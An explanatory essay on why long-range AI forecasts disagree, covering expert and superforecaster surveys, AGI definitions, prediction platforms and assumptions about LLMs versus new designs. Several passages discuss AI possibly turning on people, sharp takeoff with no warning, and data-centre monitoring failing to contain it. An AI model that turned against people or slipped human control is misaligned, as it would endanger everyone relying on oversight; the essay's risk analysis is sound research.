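# Why Long-Range AI Forecasts Disagree and How They Can Be Tested

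## What a long-range AI forecast says and who makes one

A long-range AI forecast is a prediction about what artificial intelligence will be able to do, or how it will affect people, ten or more years ahead. Such forecasts can differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked participants how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among 29 domain experts, who had specialist knowledge of AI, and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The account Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute also gives figures for extinction by 2030, which were 0.02% for the experts and 0.0001% for the superforecasters, a 200-fold difference.

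Forecasts of AI's abilities differ by decades. Most concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. In spring 2026 the median expert on one of the institute's panels expected AGI around 2050. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites an update published in November by the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress. The update's title puts an "intelligence explosion", a rapid run of AI improving AI, in 2027. A forecast for next year isn't really long-range, but it addresses the same question as the others.

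As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. In the summer, top forecasters had put the chance of AI solving at least one of the seven in 2026 at 5%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. AI systems also equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about current affairs.

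### The parts of a forecast

A complete forecast has an event, a date or deadline, a probability, and resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the event happened. In the tournament's extinction question, the event was AI killing everyone or reducing the world's population below 5,000, and the deadline was 2100.

AGI is hard to define, and forecasts use different definitions. The longest-running survey of AI researchers asks about a stricter standard, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Every task" includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The panel behind the 2050 figure had a narrower target, defined in the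 Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Someone also has to rule on whether the event has occurred. The panel's AGI question resolves when more than half the panelists agree that AGI exists. One tournament question left the ruling to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Another, on "advanced AI", used a checklist, which *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives in full. A single system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against questioners trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the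 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from 100 hours of play or less. A checklist is easy to verify, but a system could meet every criterion and still fall short of what most people mean by AGI. Voters or a named judge can apply that broader meaning, though there is some doubt about how they will do so. The HLMI survey only records opinions, and nobody has agreed to rule on when HLMI arrives.

Someone forecasting a date spreads probability over many years. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave, in aggregate, a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The median date is the year in which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, so here it is 2047. If the probability rises in a straight line between 2027 and 2047, it gains 2 percentage points a year and reaches 16% by 2030. (A gamma distribution, the type of curve the survey team fitted to each person's answers,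 gives about 17% if it passes through the same two points.) "HLMI in 2047" and "a one-in-six chance of HLMI by 2030" therefore describe the same forecast. The median alone doesn't determine the chance by 2030, because someone certain that HLMI would arrive between 2042 and 2052 could have the same median and put that chance at zero.

The panel's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Under the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional probability reaches 50% around 2057, about seven years after the headline date. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers, which may not match any single panelist's views.

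Medians can also make two groups look further apart than they are. For the tournament's checklist AI, Hadshar reports a superforecaster median of 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The nine AI experts who answered had a median of 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2100. The medians differ by 14 years, but the intervals overlap from 2035 to 2100.

### Who makes them

AI researchers mostly give their forecasts in surveys. Grace and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey in the series, which was conducted in 2016 with 352 researchers. It used the same definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so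 the series shows how opinion has changed. The respondents know the technology, but most have no track record as forecasters.

Most superforecasters earned the title in tournaments on world affairs that the Good Judgment Project ran in the 2010s, and others joined through the project's public successor, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). They usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before, and adjust it modestly for the case at hand. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has put the same questions to superforecasters, AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry.

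Prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold pool forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, and reward accuracy with points or market winnings. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that a platform needs criteria it can check, which tends to make the target easier to meet and so the forecast date earlier.

Model builders calculate a date from explicit assumptions. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model projected when there would be enough computing power to train an AI as capable as a human brain. The AI Futures Project starts from a measure called the time horizon, developed by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The project uses it to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company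 would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The resulting date depends heavily on how the model is built. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that when the group rebuilt its model in late 2025, the date for full coding automation moved three to five years later.

Company leaders give dates in interviews and essays, usually without publishing a calculation. They know about systems that outsiders have not seen, but they also have a commercial interest in AI.

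| Forecasters | When they answered | Event | Central date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | late 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| Panel experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | spring 2026 | AGI by panel vote, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| Panel superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | spring 2026 | same | 2047 |
| Metaculus users (Sarma and colleagues) | early 2026 | AGI by the platform's criteria | about 2033 |
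| Cotra's model (Sarma and colleagues) | 2020 | transformative AI, with effects like the Industrial Revolution's | about 2050 |
| Some company leaders (Sarma and colleagues) | early 2026 | AGI | within one to four years |

The table's rows cover different events and forecasts made at different times, so they can't be ranked against each other. Whether forecasters are experts or generalists is a poor guide to whether they expect early or late dates. On the 2026 panel, the superforecasters' median is slightly earlier than the experts', but in the 2022 tournament the superforecasters expected slower progress.

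### Capability, use and harm

An AI forecast may concern a capability that a system shows in a laboratory, its wide use in the economy, or the harm it does. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector. Software can spread much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so forecasters also have to estimate the lag between a capability and its economic effects.

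Harm can come before the end of this sequence, because a system that can help build a weapon may be dangerous even while few people have access to it. Widespread use also may not lead to catastrophe, even if the system is in every office.

A follow-up survey after the 2022 tournament helps separate disagreement about AI capability from disagreement about harm in the extinction forecasts. AGI was defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly. The median superforecaster gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance, and the median AI expert gave it 20%. If AGI did arrive by then, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and experts put it at 6%. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 0.13% for superforecasters and 1.2% for experts, which is roughly nine times as high. The experts' higher probability of AGI accounts for a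 factor of 1.5, and their higher probability of extinction given AGI accounts for a factor of six. This calculation is rough because it multiplies medians, and it leaves out AGI that arrives after 2070. Still, most of the gap seems to come from disagreement about what AGI would do once it existed, rather than about when it would arrive.

Being right about one target is thus weak evidence of being right about another. Someone can predict a test score by extending a curve, but predicting revenue requires a view on prices and on how quickly firms change their habits, and predicting extinction requires a view on whether AI would turn on people and whether they could stop it. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in a survey about 2025, the same forecasters were collectively about right on AI's benchmark scores, too low on revenue and too high on how much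 the public would care. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as people who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions settled so far and their estimates of long-run danger.

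### Same data, no track record

Forecasters often still disagree after sharing information, so differences in what they know can't be the only cause. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, reach very different conclusions about both timelines and risks. They cite a 2025 panel question on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, to which a quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2022 tournament, both sides' forecasts were roughly unchanged after four months of discussion with incentives for good arguments.

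The Millennium question at least got an answer within about a year. HLMI and extinction have not happened, so nobody has a record of forecasting them. Existing records cover much shorter spans. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. This shows real skill, but only at forecasting less than a year ahead. AI forecasters have no long-range record either.

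Waiting will not settle every question, either. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, a forecaster who gave extinction a 3% chance will have given the actual outcome 97%, and one who said 0.38% will have given it 99.62%. The second forecast will have done better by a factor of only 1.03, which is why the blog Astral Codex Ten remarked that we would learn very little from survival about who was right. If extinction does occur, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Some questions about AI capabilities are more informative and resolve sooner. The tournament's next batch resolves in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, though only five of those experts answered. An affirmation would favour the experts' figure by nine to one, compared with a factor of about 1.09 in the superforecasters' favour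 if he has not affirmed it.

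## How wording and the choice of respondents change the answer

Much of the disagreement between published AI forecasts comes from people answering different questions. On the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, experts and superforecasters gave median dates three years apart for the same question about AGI. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, random samples of the same population answered two questions with nearly the same meaning, and their dates were 69 years apart.

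### How the AI Impacts surveys work

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run that survey four times. It writes to people who published at leading AI venues in the previous year, rather than choosing experts by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team added three conferences and a journal, and wrote to about 20,000 addresses. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views on risk. It offered $50 for about 15 minutes of work.

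The newest round ran in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of the automation of all occupations by 2098.

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | HLMI, 50% chance | All occupations, 50% chance | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
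| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues give each respondent one of two question formats at random. In the fixed-probability format, respondents name the years by which an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. In the fixed-year format, they give the chance that it happens within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the last interval is 40 years instead of 50, an old mistake that the team kept so that rounds stay comparable. The format alone made a large difference in 2023, when the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away in the fixed-probability group and 34 years away in the fixed-year group. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the team weights them equally. The headline year of 2047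 is a blend of roughly 2040 and 2057.

The gamma curve fitted to person i's answers, F<sub>i</sub>(t), gives that person's probability that the event has happened by year t. The aggregate is the average of these curves, F(t) = (1/n) Σ F<sub>i</sub>(t). Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and objected that a gamma curve has only two parameters, so it usually can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. However, using curves that pass through all three points barely changes the aggregate.

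The choice of average matters more. If three people put the chance of an event by 2050 at 5%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%. Adamczewski uses the median, but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

### Every task or every occupation

The survey defines "full automation of labour" as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Its definition of HLMI is almost the same but refers to tasks instead of occupations, and both questions instruct respondents to ignore adoption. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so a consistent forecaster would date full automation no later than HLMI. In every round, however, researchers have dated it at least 56 years later than HLMI.

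The team assigns questions at random, so differences between respondents can't explain the gap between the HLMI and full-automation forecasts. Curve-fitting didn't create the gap either, because it appears in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates. In the fixed-probability format, the median answer was 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI and 70 years for a 50% chance of full automation. In the fixed-year format, the median answer was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, but only a 10% chance of full automation within 50 years.

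Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for the gap. One of several explanations they suggest is that only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so respondents to the labour question might have allowed for wars or collapses. It is very hard to believe that this explains the whole gap. In the raw answers, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation. If full automation follows from HLMI, disruption could account for that difference only if respondents thought disruption at least 93% likely within 20 years, because 2% is a fifteenth of 30%.

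Two results from the same survey count against one possible explanation, that people picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. Respondents expected AI to be able to physically wire a new house in 17 years, sooner than the 24 years they gave for HLMI. And when they named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences.

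Respondents may also have taken automation to mean that machines have actually replaced the workers, despite the instruction. The mistake is easy to make, since Sarma and colleagues themselves describe the labour question as requiring economic deployment. But to explain the answers, the lag between capability and replacement would have to be longer than the two to four decades that American factories took to adopt electricity. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* dates capability and use separately, and gives even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. Replacing the last human in the last occupation would take longer than that, so misreading could be part of the explanation, though probably not all of it.

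The remaining candidate is the order of the questions. Before the labour question, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last. Thinking about hard cases first may lead people to give a later date. Other answers also suggest that people give later dates for particular hard things than for "every task". In 2023 the aggregate dates for surgeons and AI researchers were both later than the date for HLMI, which ought to include their work. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in the 2024 round the median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054, twelve years after the date for machines doing everything. Question order looks like the best of the explanations, but a proper test would ask some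 respondents the labour question without giving them the list of occupations first.

It is still unclear which date better reflects what researchers believe. In 2023 the team also asked respondents how far their own area had come towards human level since they started in it, then extended that rate. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the HLMI answer of 24 than to the labour answer of 93. But one area reaching human level is a much smaller achievement than all of them reaching it. Adamczewski treats the HLMI and labour questions as versions of the same question and pools the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

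Articles that cite the 2023 survey rarely report the later date, the one for full automation. Adamczewski checked 20 of them and found that six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither.

### Definitions that a platform can check

Looser definitions of human-level AI produce earlier forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, defined it as AI that does more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such AI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The Cybernews survey is small and nearly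 two years newer than the last AI Impacts survey, so wording explains only part of the difference.

Prediction platforms loosen the definition for a further reason: the criteria they can check are mostly existing tests. Metaculus has two AGI questions. The weaker one, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), asks for a single system that meets four criteria, all of them "easily completable by a typical college-educated human", as Metaculus puts it:

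- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for conversational programs
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are short language puzzles that depend on everyday knowledge
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

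The system also has to be "unified", which rules out a bundle of specialised programs. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* gives the example that it should be able to talk through its reasoning on an exam problem. None of the listed criteria requires it to perform a job.

The stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a system to do things that "at least some humans" can do. Its Turing test lasts two hours, allows images and audio as well as text, and has judges who deliberately ask difficult questions. The system must also meet a robotics threshold. In 2025 the Metaculus medians were November 2027 for the weaker question and June 2033 for the stronger, so the stricter criteria added between five and six years. Even the stronger version may be too easy. Traders in a small play-money market, Manifold's *Is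 Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put a 76% chance on the market's creator not feeling comfortable calling the system that settles the question AGI.

Checkable criteria can also delay the date when a question resolves. The weaker question requires a direct demonstration, so a system that could meet all four criteria doesn't count until somebody shows it doing so. One criterion involves a 1980s video game, and few companies have a commercial reason to test their best model on it.

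### Who answers

People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to work on it, and perhaps more reason to answer a survey about it. An early survey, which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, shows this problem. It sampled groups that included the 100 most-cited AI authors, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and participants at two conferences on AGI (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019). The AGI group was the most eager to reply, and only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the most-cited list (*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, 2017).

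Inviting everyone who published at certain venues avoids much of this, but it probably left staff at leading AI companies underrepresented in the 2024 sample, because those companies have published less at those venues in recent years. If those staff share their leaders' expectations, the survey's dates are later than a survey of the whole field would give.

Then there are the 85% or 90% who don't reply. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers unworried by AI risk might never have opened the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers that the invitation did not mention risk, that 95% of those who started reached the end, and that only about 10% had given the social impact of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought. Respondents who had hardly thought about it gave the same median chance of human extinction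 or permanent disempowerment as everyone else, 5%. (Those who had thought about it a lot gave 9%, but worry may be what made them think about it.)

The team also looked up 369 people who had replied in 2023 and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with over 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the base rate, though citation counts had no significant effect on the dates respondents gave for HLMI.

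Researchers who studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, but they replied at 84% of the base rate. They made up about 39% of the respondents whose region is known, and would have made up about 46% if they had replied at the base rate. Correcting for this would move the average date earlier by roughly a year, which is much smaller than the effects of wording.

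Letting people volunteer for a survey makes more difference. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey of 421 volunteers, held between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, almost the same weeks as the latest AI Impacts round. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, compared with 2042 for the invited researchers. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Epoch AI gives the definition of HLMI as "every task", while the AI Futures Project describes the same question as covering every cognitive task, so part of the 12-year difference may come from whether physical tasks were counted.

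Groups can also differ on narrower questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on whether AI would soon fit as much progress into two years as occurred in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters.

### The same question, and still far apart

Similar medians can hide very different individual views. Among researchers who answered the HLMI question in the fixed-probability format in 2023, the 15th percentile for the time until a 50% chance of HLMI was 7 years, and the 85th was 50 years. In the other format, the 15th and 85th percentiles for the probability of HLMI within 20 years were 4% and 75%. All these researchers had read the same definitions. They also seem to underestimate how much they disagree, since only 10% of those asked thought their view of the timing differed "a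 lot" from the typical researcher's.

Forecasts vary widely even among people in the same profession. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 study led by the economist Ezra Karger, in which economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public considered the same three scenarios for 2030. The groups' answers looked rather similar, but people within each group disagreed widely.

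Sarma and colleagues, in a review for the research organisation RAND, find that people with the same data still disagree when they share a definition. They trace the remaining disagreement to beliefs about AI itself, starting with whether current methods can reach AGI at all. Even forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagree, though they work together, share a model and a set of definitions, and were responding to the same new estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), their probabilities that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, more than a threefold difference in the odds.

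## What forecasters assume about the kind of AI that will get there

Forecasters who share a definition of AGI may still have different machines in mind. Nearly all of today's leading systems are large language models (LLMs). Some forecasters expect AGI to be an LLM, some expect an LLM with an important part added or replaced, and some expect a different kind of system. These assumptions affect when they expect AGI to arrive and how dangerous they expect it to be.

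Strictly, an AI system's architecture is the layout of its neural network: how many simple computing units it has, which of them connect, and how signals pass between them. Forecasters often use the word more loosely to include how developers train the network. Most LLMs use a layout from 2017 called the transformer. In pre-training, the network predicts each next word in trillions of words of text, and a training program adjusts the strengths of its connections to make the right word slightly more probable. In reinforcement learning, the network then attempts tasks such as maths problems, and the program adjusts the connections to make successful attempts more likely. After training, the connections stay fixed, so the model can pick up something new only from its context, the text it is processing during a conversation or a job.

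The claim that "LLMs can't become AGI" is ambiguous. A reader's comment on Steven Byrnes's *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) separates three versions of it: the present set-up might fail to reach AGI however large it gets; a transformer trained to predict text might fail, while one with other data or goals succeeds; or a language model might succeed, but only with a different architecture or training process. Someone could hold any of these views and still expect AGI soon, because developers can change one part and keep the rest.

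### Present methods are enough

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks present methods will probably be enough. He wrote the idea down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and in February 2026 he said in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he still holds it. In his view, seven factors matter much more than clever new methods: computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working at any scale, and two factors that keep the calculations numerically stable.

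Amodei's main evidence is the scaling laws, consistent patterns in how performance improves as developers use more computing power and data. He says the same pattern now appears in reinforcement learning, where scores on many kinds of task rise with the logarithm of training time. Each tenfold increase in training time therefore adds roughly the same number of points.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster interviewing Amodei, raised an objection that he loosely attributed to Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. A system with the core of human learning wouldn't need special exercises to learn Excel or a web browser, so perhaps companies are scaling the wrong thing. Amodei replied that the exercises aren't meant to cover every skill. GPT-1, an early language model, learned from a narrow set of fiction and handled other text poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and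 began to generalise. He expects similar generalisation as reinforcement learning spreads from maths contests to other work. He concedes that it is puzzling that models need trillions of words when people don't. He guesses that training is somewhere between evolution and a lifetime's learning, because a brain starts with inherited structure and a network starts with random numbers.

Amodei continues the trend to estimate when "powerful AI" will arrive, meaning AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He gave it a 90% chance of arriving within ten years and had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take one to three. He attributed half of the remaining 10% to shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan, and half to tasks where nobody can quickly check success, such as planning a mission to Mars. In June 2026, he wrote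 in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that the scaling laws need to hold for only "a year or two longer". A shortage of computing power, predicted for around 2028 by Astral Codex Ten, could prevent that.

Amodei, however, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that powerful AI will probably resemble today's LLMs but might have a different architecture. If a new design produced it in 2028, his date would be right even though his reason for it was at least partly wrong.

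The AI Futures Project, whose AI 2027 scenario has present methods leading to superintelligence, relies more on AI doing AI research. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) predicts that a loop of self-improvement will start within 2 to 10 years and cause a profound jump in capability. The forecast therefore depends less on LLMs being sufficient, because large numbers of AIs doing research might find whatever LLMs lack.

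The assumption that AGI will descend from today's models also matters for risk. If it is right, people will see weaker versions first, and what researchers learn about those versions should partly apply to AGI. Amodei draws on current models in this way. He reports that they absorb many humanlike "personas" from text and that later training mostly selects among them, which doesn't fit the old picture of an AI pursuing one goal at any cost. He therefore rejects the claim, argued from first principles, that AI will probably turn on people, though he calls it a real risk. This reassurance would no longer apply if AGI came from a system that didn't learn from human text.

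He also expects a soft takeoff, meaning a gradual climb from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In February 2026 he estimated that coding models sped up Anthropic's work by 15–20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier, and he expected the figure to keep growing smoothly. AI 2027 assumes the same kind of AI but predicts a much sharper climb, which would leave less time to act on any warning.

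### A component is missing

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, agrees that deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) is the right base but thinks LLMs are a dead end. According to Sarma and colleagues' summary, he argues that LLMs have no grounding in the senses, can't plan, and lack a world model (an internal way to predict how the world will change and how an action would affect it).

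In 2022 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an alternative called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. One part of the network turns an observation, such as the start of a video, into an abstract summary called an embedding, and another part does the same for what comes next. The system learns to predict the later embedding from the earlier one. Because it doesn't have to reproduce details such as every leaf on a tree, it can use its capacity for whatever determines what happens next. A planner could then compare possible actions by predicting the results of each.

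Other researchers name different gaps. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that deep learning is enough on its own and would combine it with symbolic reasoning, in which a program applies explicit rules to variables, as in algebra. François Chollet, an AI researcher, stresses the ability to solve problems unlike anything in the training data. In 2019 he designed ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that memorised patterns shouldn't help solve. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored about 85% on a harder version released in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 70%. Sarma and colleagues think it's unclear whether the models reason better or have adapted to the puzzles' format. That doubt is fair, but if a high score on a test built to reveal the limit may not be evidence against it, the limit is hard to use in a forecast until someone specifies what evidence would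 be.

Patel's own candidate is continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job. He told Amodei that he still hires people for simple text tasks. A model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but he can't coach it over six months as he would an employee. Amodei answered that coding agents get the same benefit by reading a whole codebase into their context. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase already records what a newcomer would have to learn. His objection seems right for many office jobs, where much of that knowledge is in colleagues' heads.

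Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports conflicting predictions about when this gap will close. In June 2025 Patel wrote that nobody would close it within the next few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed that it was a major obstacle. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. That deadline is near, but "satisfying" is too vague to check. In February Amodei saw a good chance of a solution within a year or two, and he has suggested that longer contexts might be enough. If they are, forecasters could still disagree about whether present methods sufficed or the missing component arrived.

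The best general argument for a missing component is that developers may run out of the inputs that have improved models so far. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up the stock of good public human text between 2026 and 2032. Models also still fail on some unfamiliar problems and on long chains of reasoning. In the strongest version of the argument, LLMs can't even invent their own replacement, because that takes a conceptual leap that only people can make. This version is harder to defend now that models are making progress on unsolved mathematical problems, as Amodei pointed out in January 2026. But proofs are easy to check, so progress in mathematics may be a poor guide to work where success is harder to recognise.

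LeCun thinks human-level AI needs something new, but in October 2024 he said it would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later dates. Others often infer a late date from the same need. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things which have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. In its usual form, something that has lasted T years has a probability of T/(T + t) of lasting at least another t years. The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally large advance is 1 − 9/12, or 25%, within three years and 50% within nine, by 2035. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within a little over five years and 50% within 16, by 2042.

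The rule is crude because it ignores how hard the missing part is, and the next big advance may not be the one AGI requires. Still, it shows that "LLMs aren't enough" is weak evidence on its own that AGI will arrive in the 2050s.

How much warning people get would depend on how the missing component arrives. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and the data centres needed for that now exist. A company that found the right component in 2030 could quickly train it at full size, after LLMs' limits had reassured people for years. Safety results would only partly carry over. Findings about how an LLM handles language might still apply, but a new planning system would need its own tests.

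### A brain-like design will overtake language models

Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects LLMs to keep improving but never become AGI. He compares them to chess engines, which get stronger every year but no closer to running the world. Byrnes (2025) gives a concrete test in *Foom & Doom 1*. People can found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue, but he thinks no LLM will ever do so without human intervention.

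His argument starts from the human cortex, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning system that begins without knowledge. The instructions for the whole brain fit in a small genome, yet the same brain design has produced farming, science and rockets. He concludes that a relatively simple and very powerful way of learning exists, and that researchers are trying to work out what it is but have not yet succeeded.

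Byrnes argues that LLMs get most of their ability from imitating human text, which makes them useful early but then leaves them near the level of what people already know. He expects a brain-like system to be more like AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled human would take a great deal of work, but getting it far past that level would take little more. He guesses that training it to human level would need something like one gaming graphics card, and that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. By his reading, the same progress takes millions of person-years in the AI 2027 scenario.

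A formula from Nick Bostrom shows how both can arrive at a sharp takeoff:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. In AI 2027, recalcitrance is high and rising, but optimisation power rises faster because AI does the research. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once somebody has the right design, so a small team could make progress just as fast without help from AI.

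He says the new design will arrive "probably 5 to 25 years" from June 2025 (2030 to 2050), but doesn't claim to know. His views on risk are firmer. He expects the design to go from looking irrelevant to superintelligence within two years, and perhaps in only a few weeks. He thinks there would be no warning from accidents, because nobody would have sold or widely used a weaker version. In his view, tens of thousands of groups could afford to train it, so monitoring large data centres would be nearly useless, and most safety research on LLMs would be about the wrong system. He has also argued that a pause on training giant models could backfire by pushing researchers towards better algorithms. In February 2026 he told Liron, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he puts the probability of doom at about 90%.

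In a long reply beneath the essay, one commenter objects that a weaker version of any new design should come first. On this view, researchers would probably find an inefficient form of the brain's method before the efficient one, run it on a large cluster, and combine it with LLMs. The combined system would then be doing a good part of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter also disputes the AlphaZero comparison, estimating that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times more computing.

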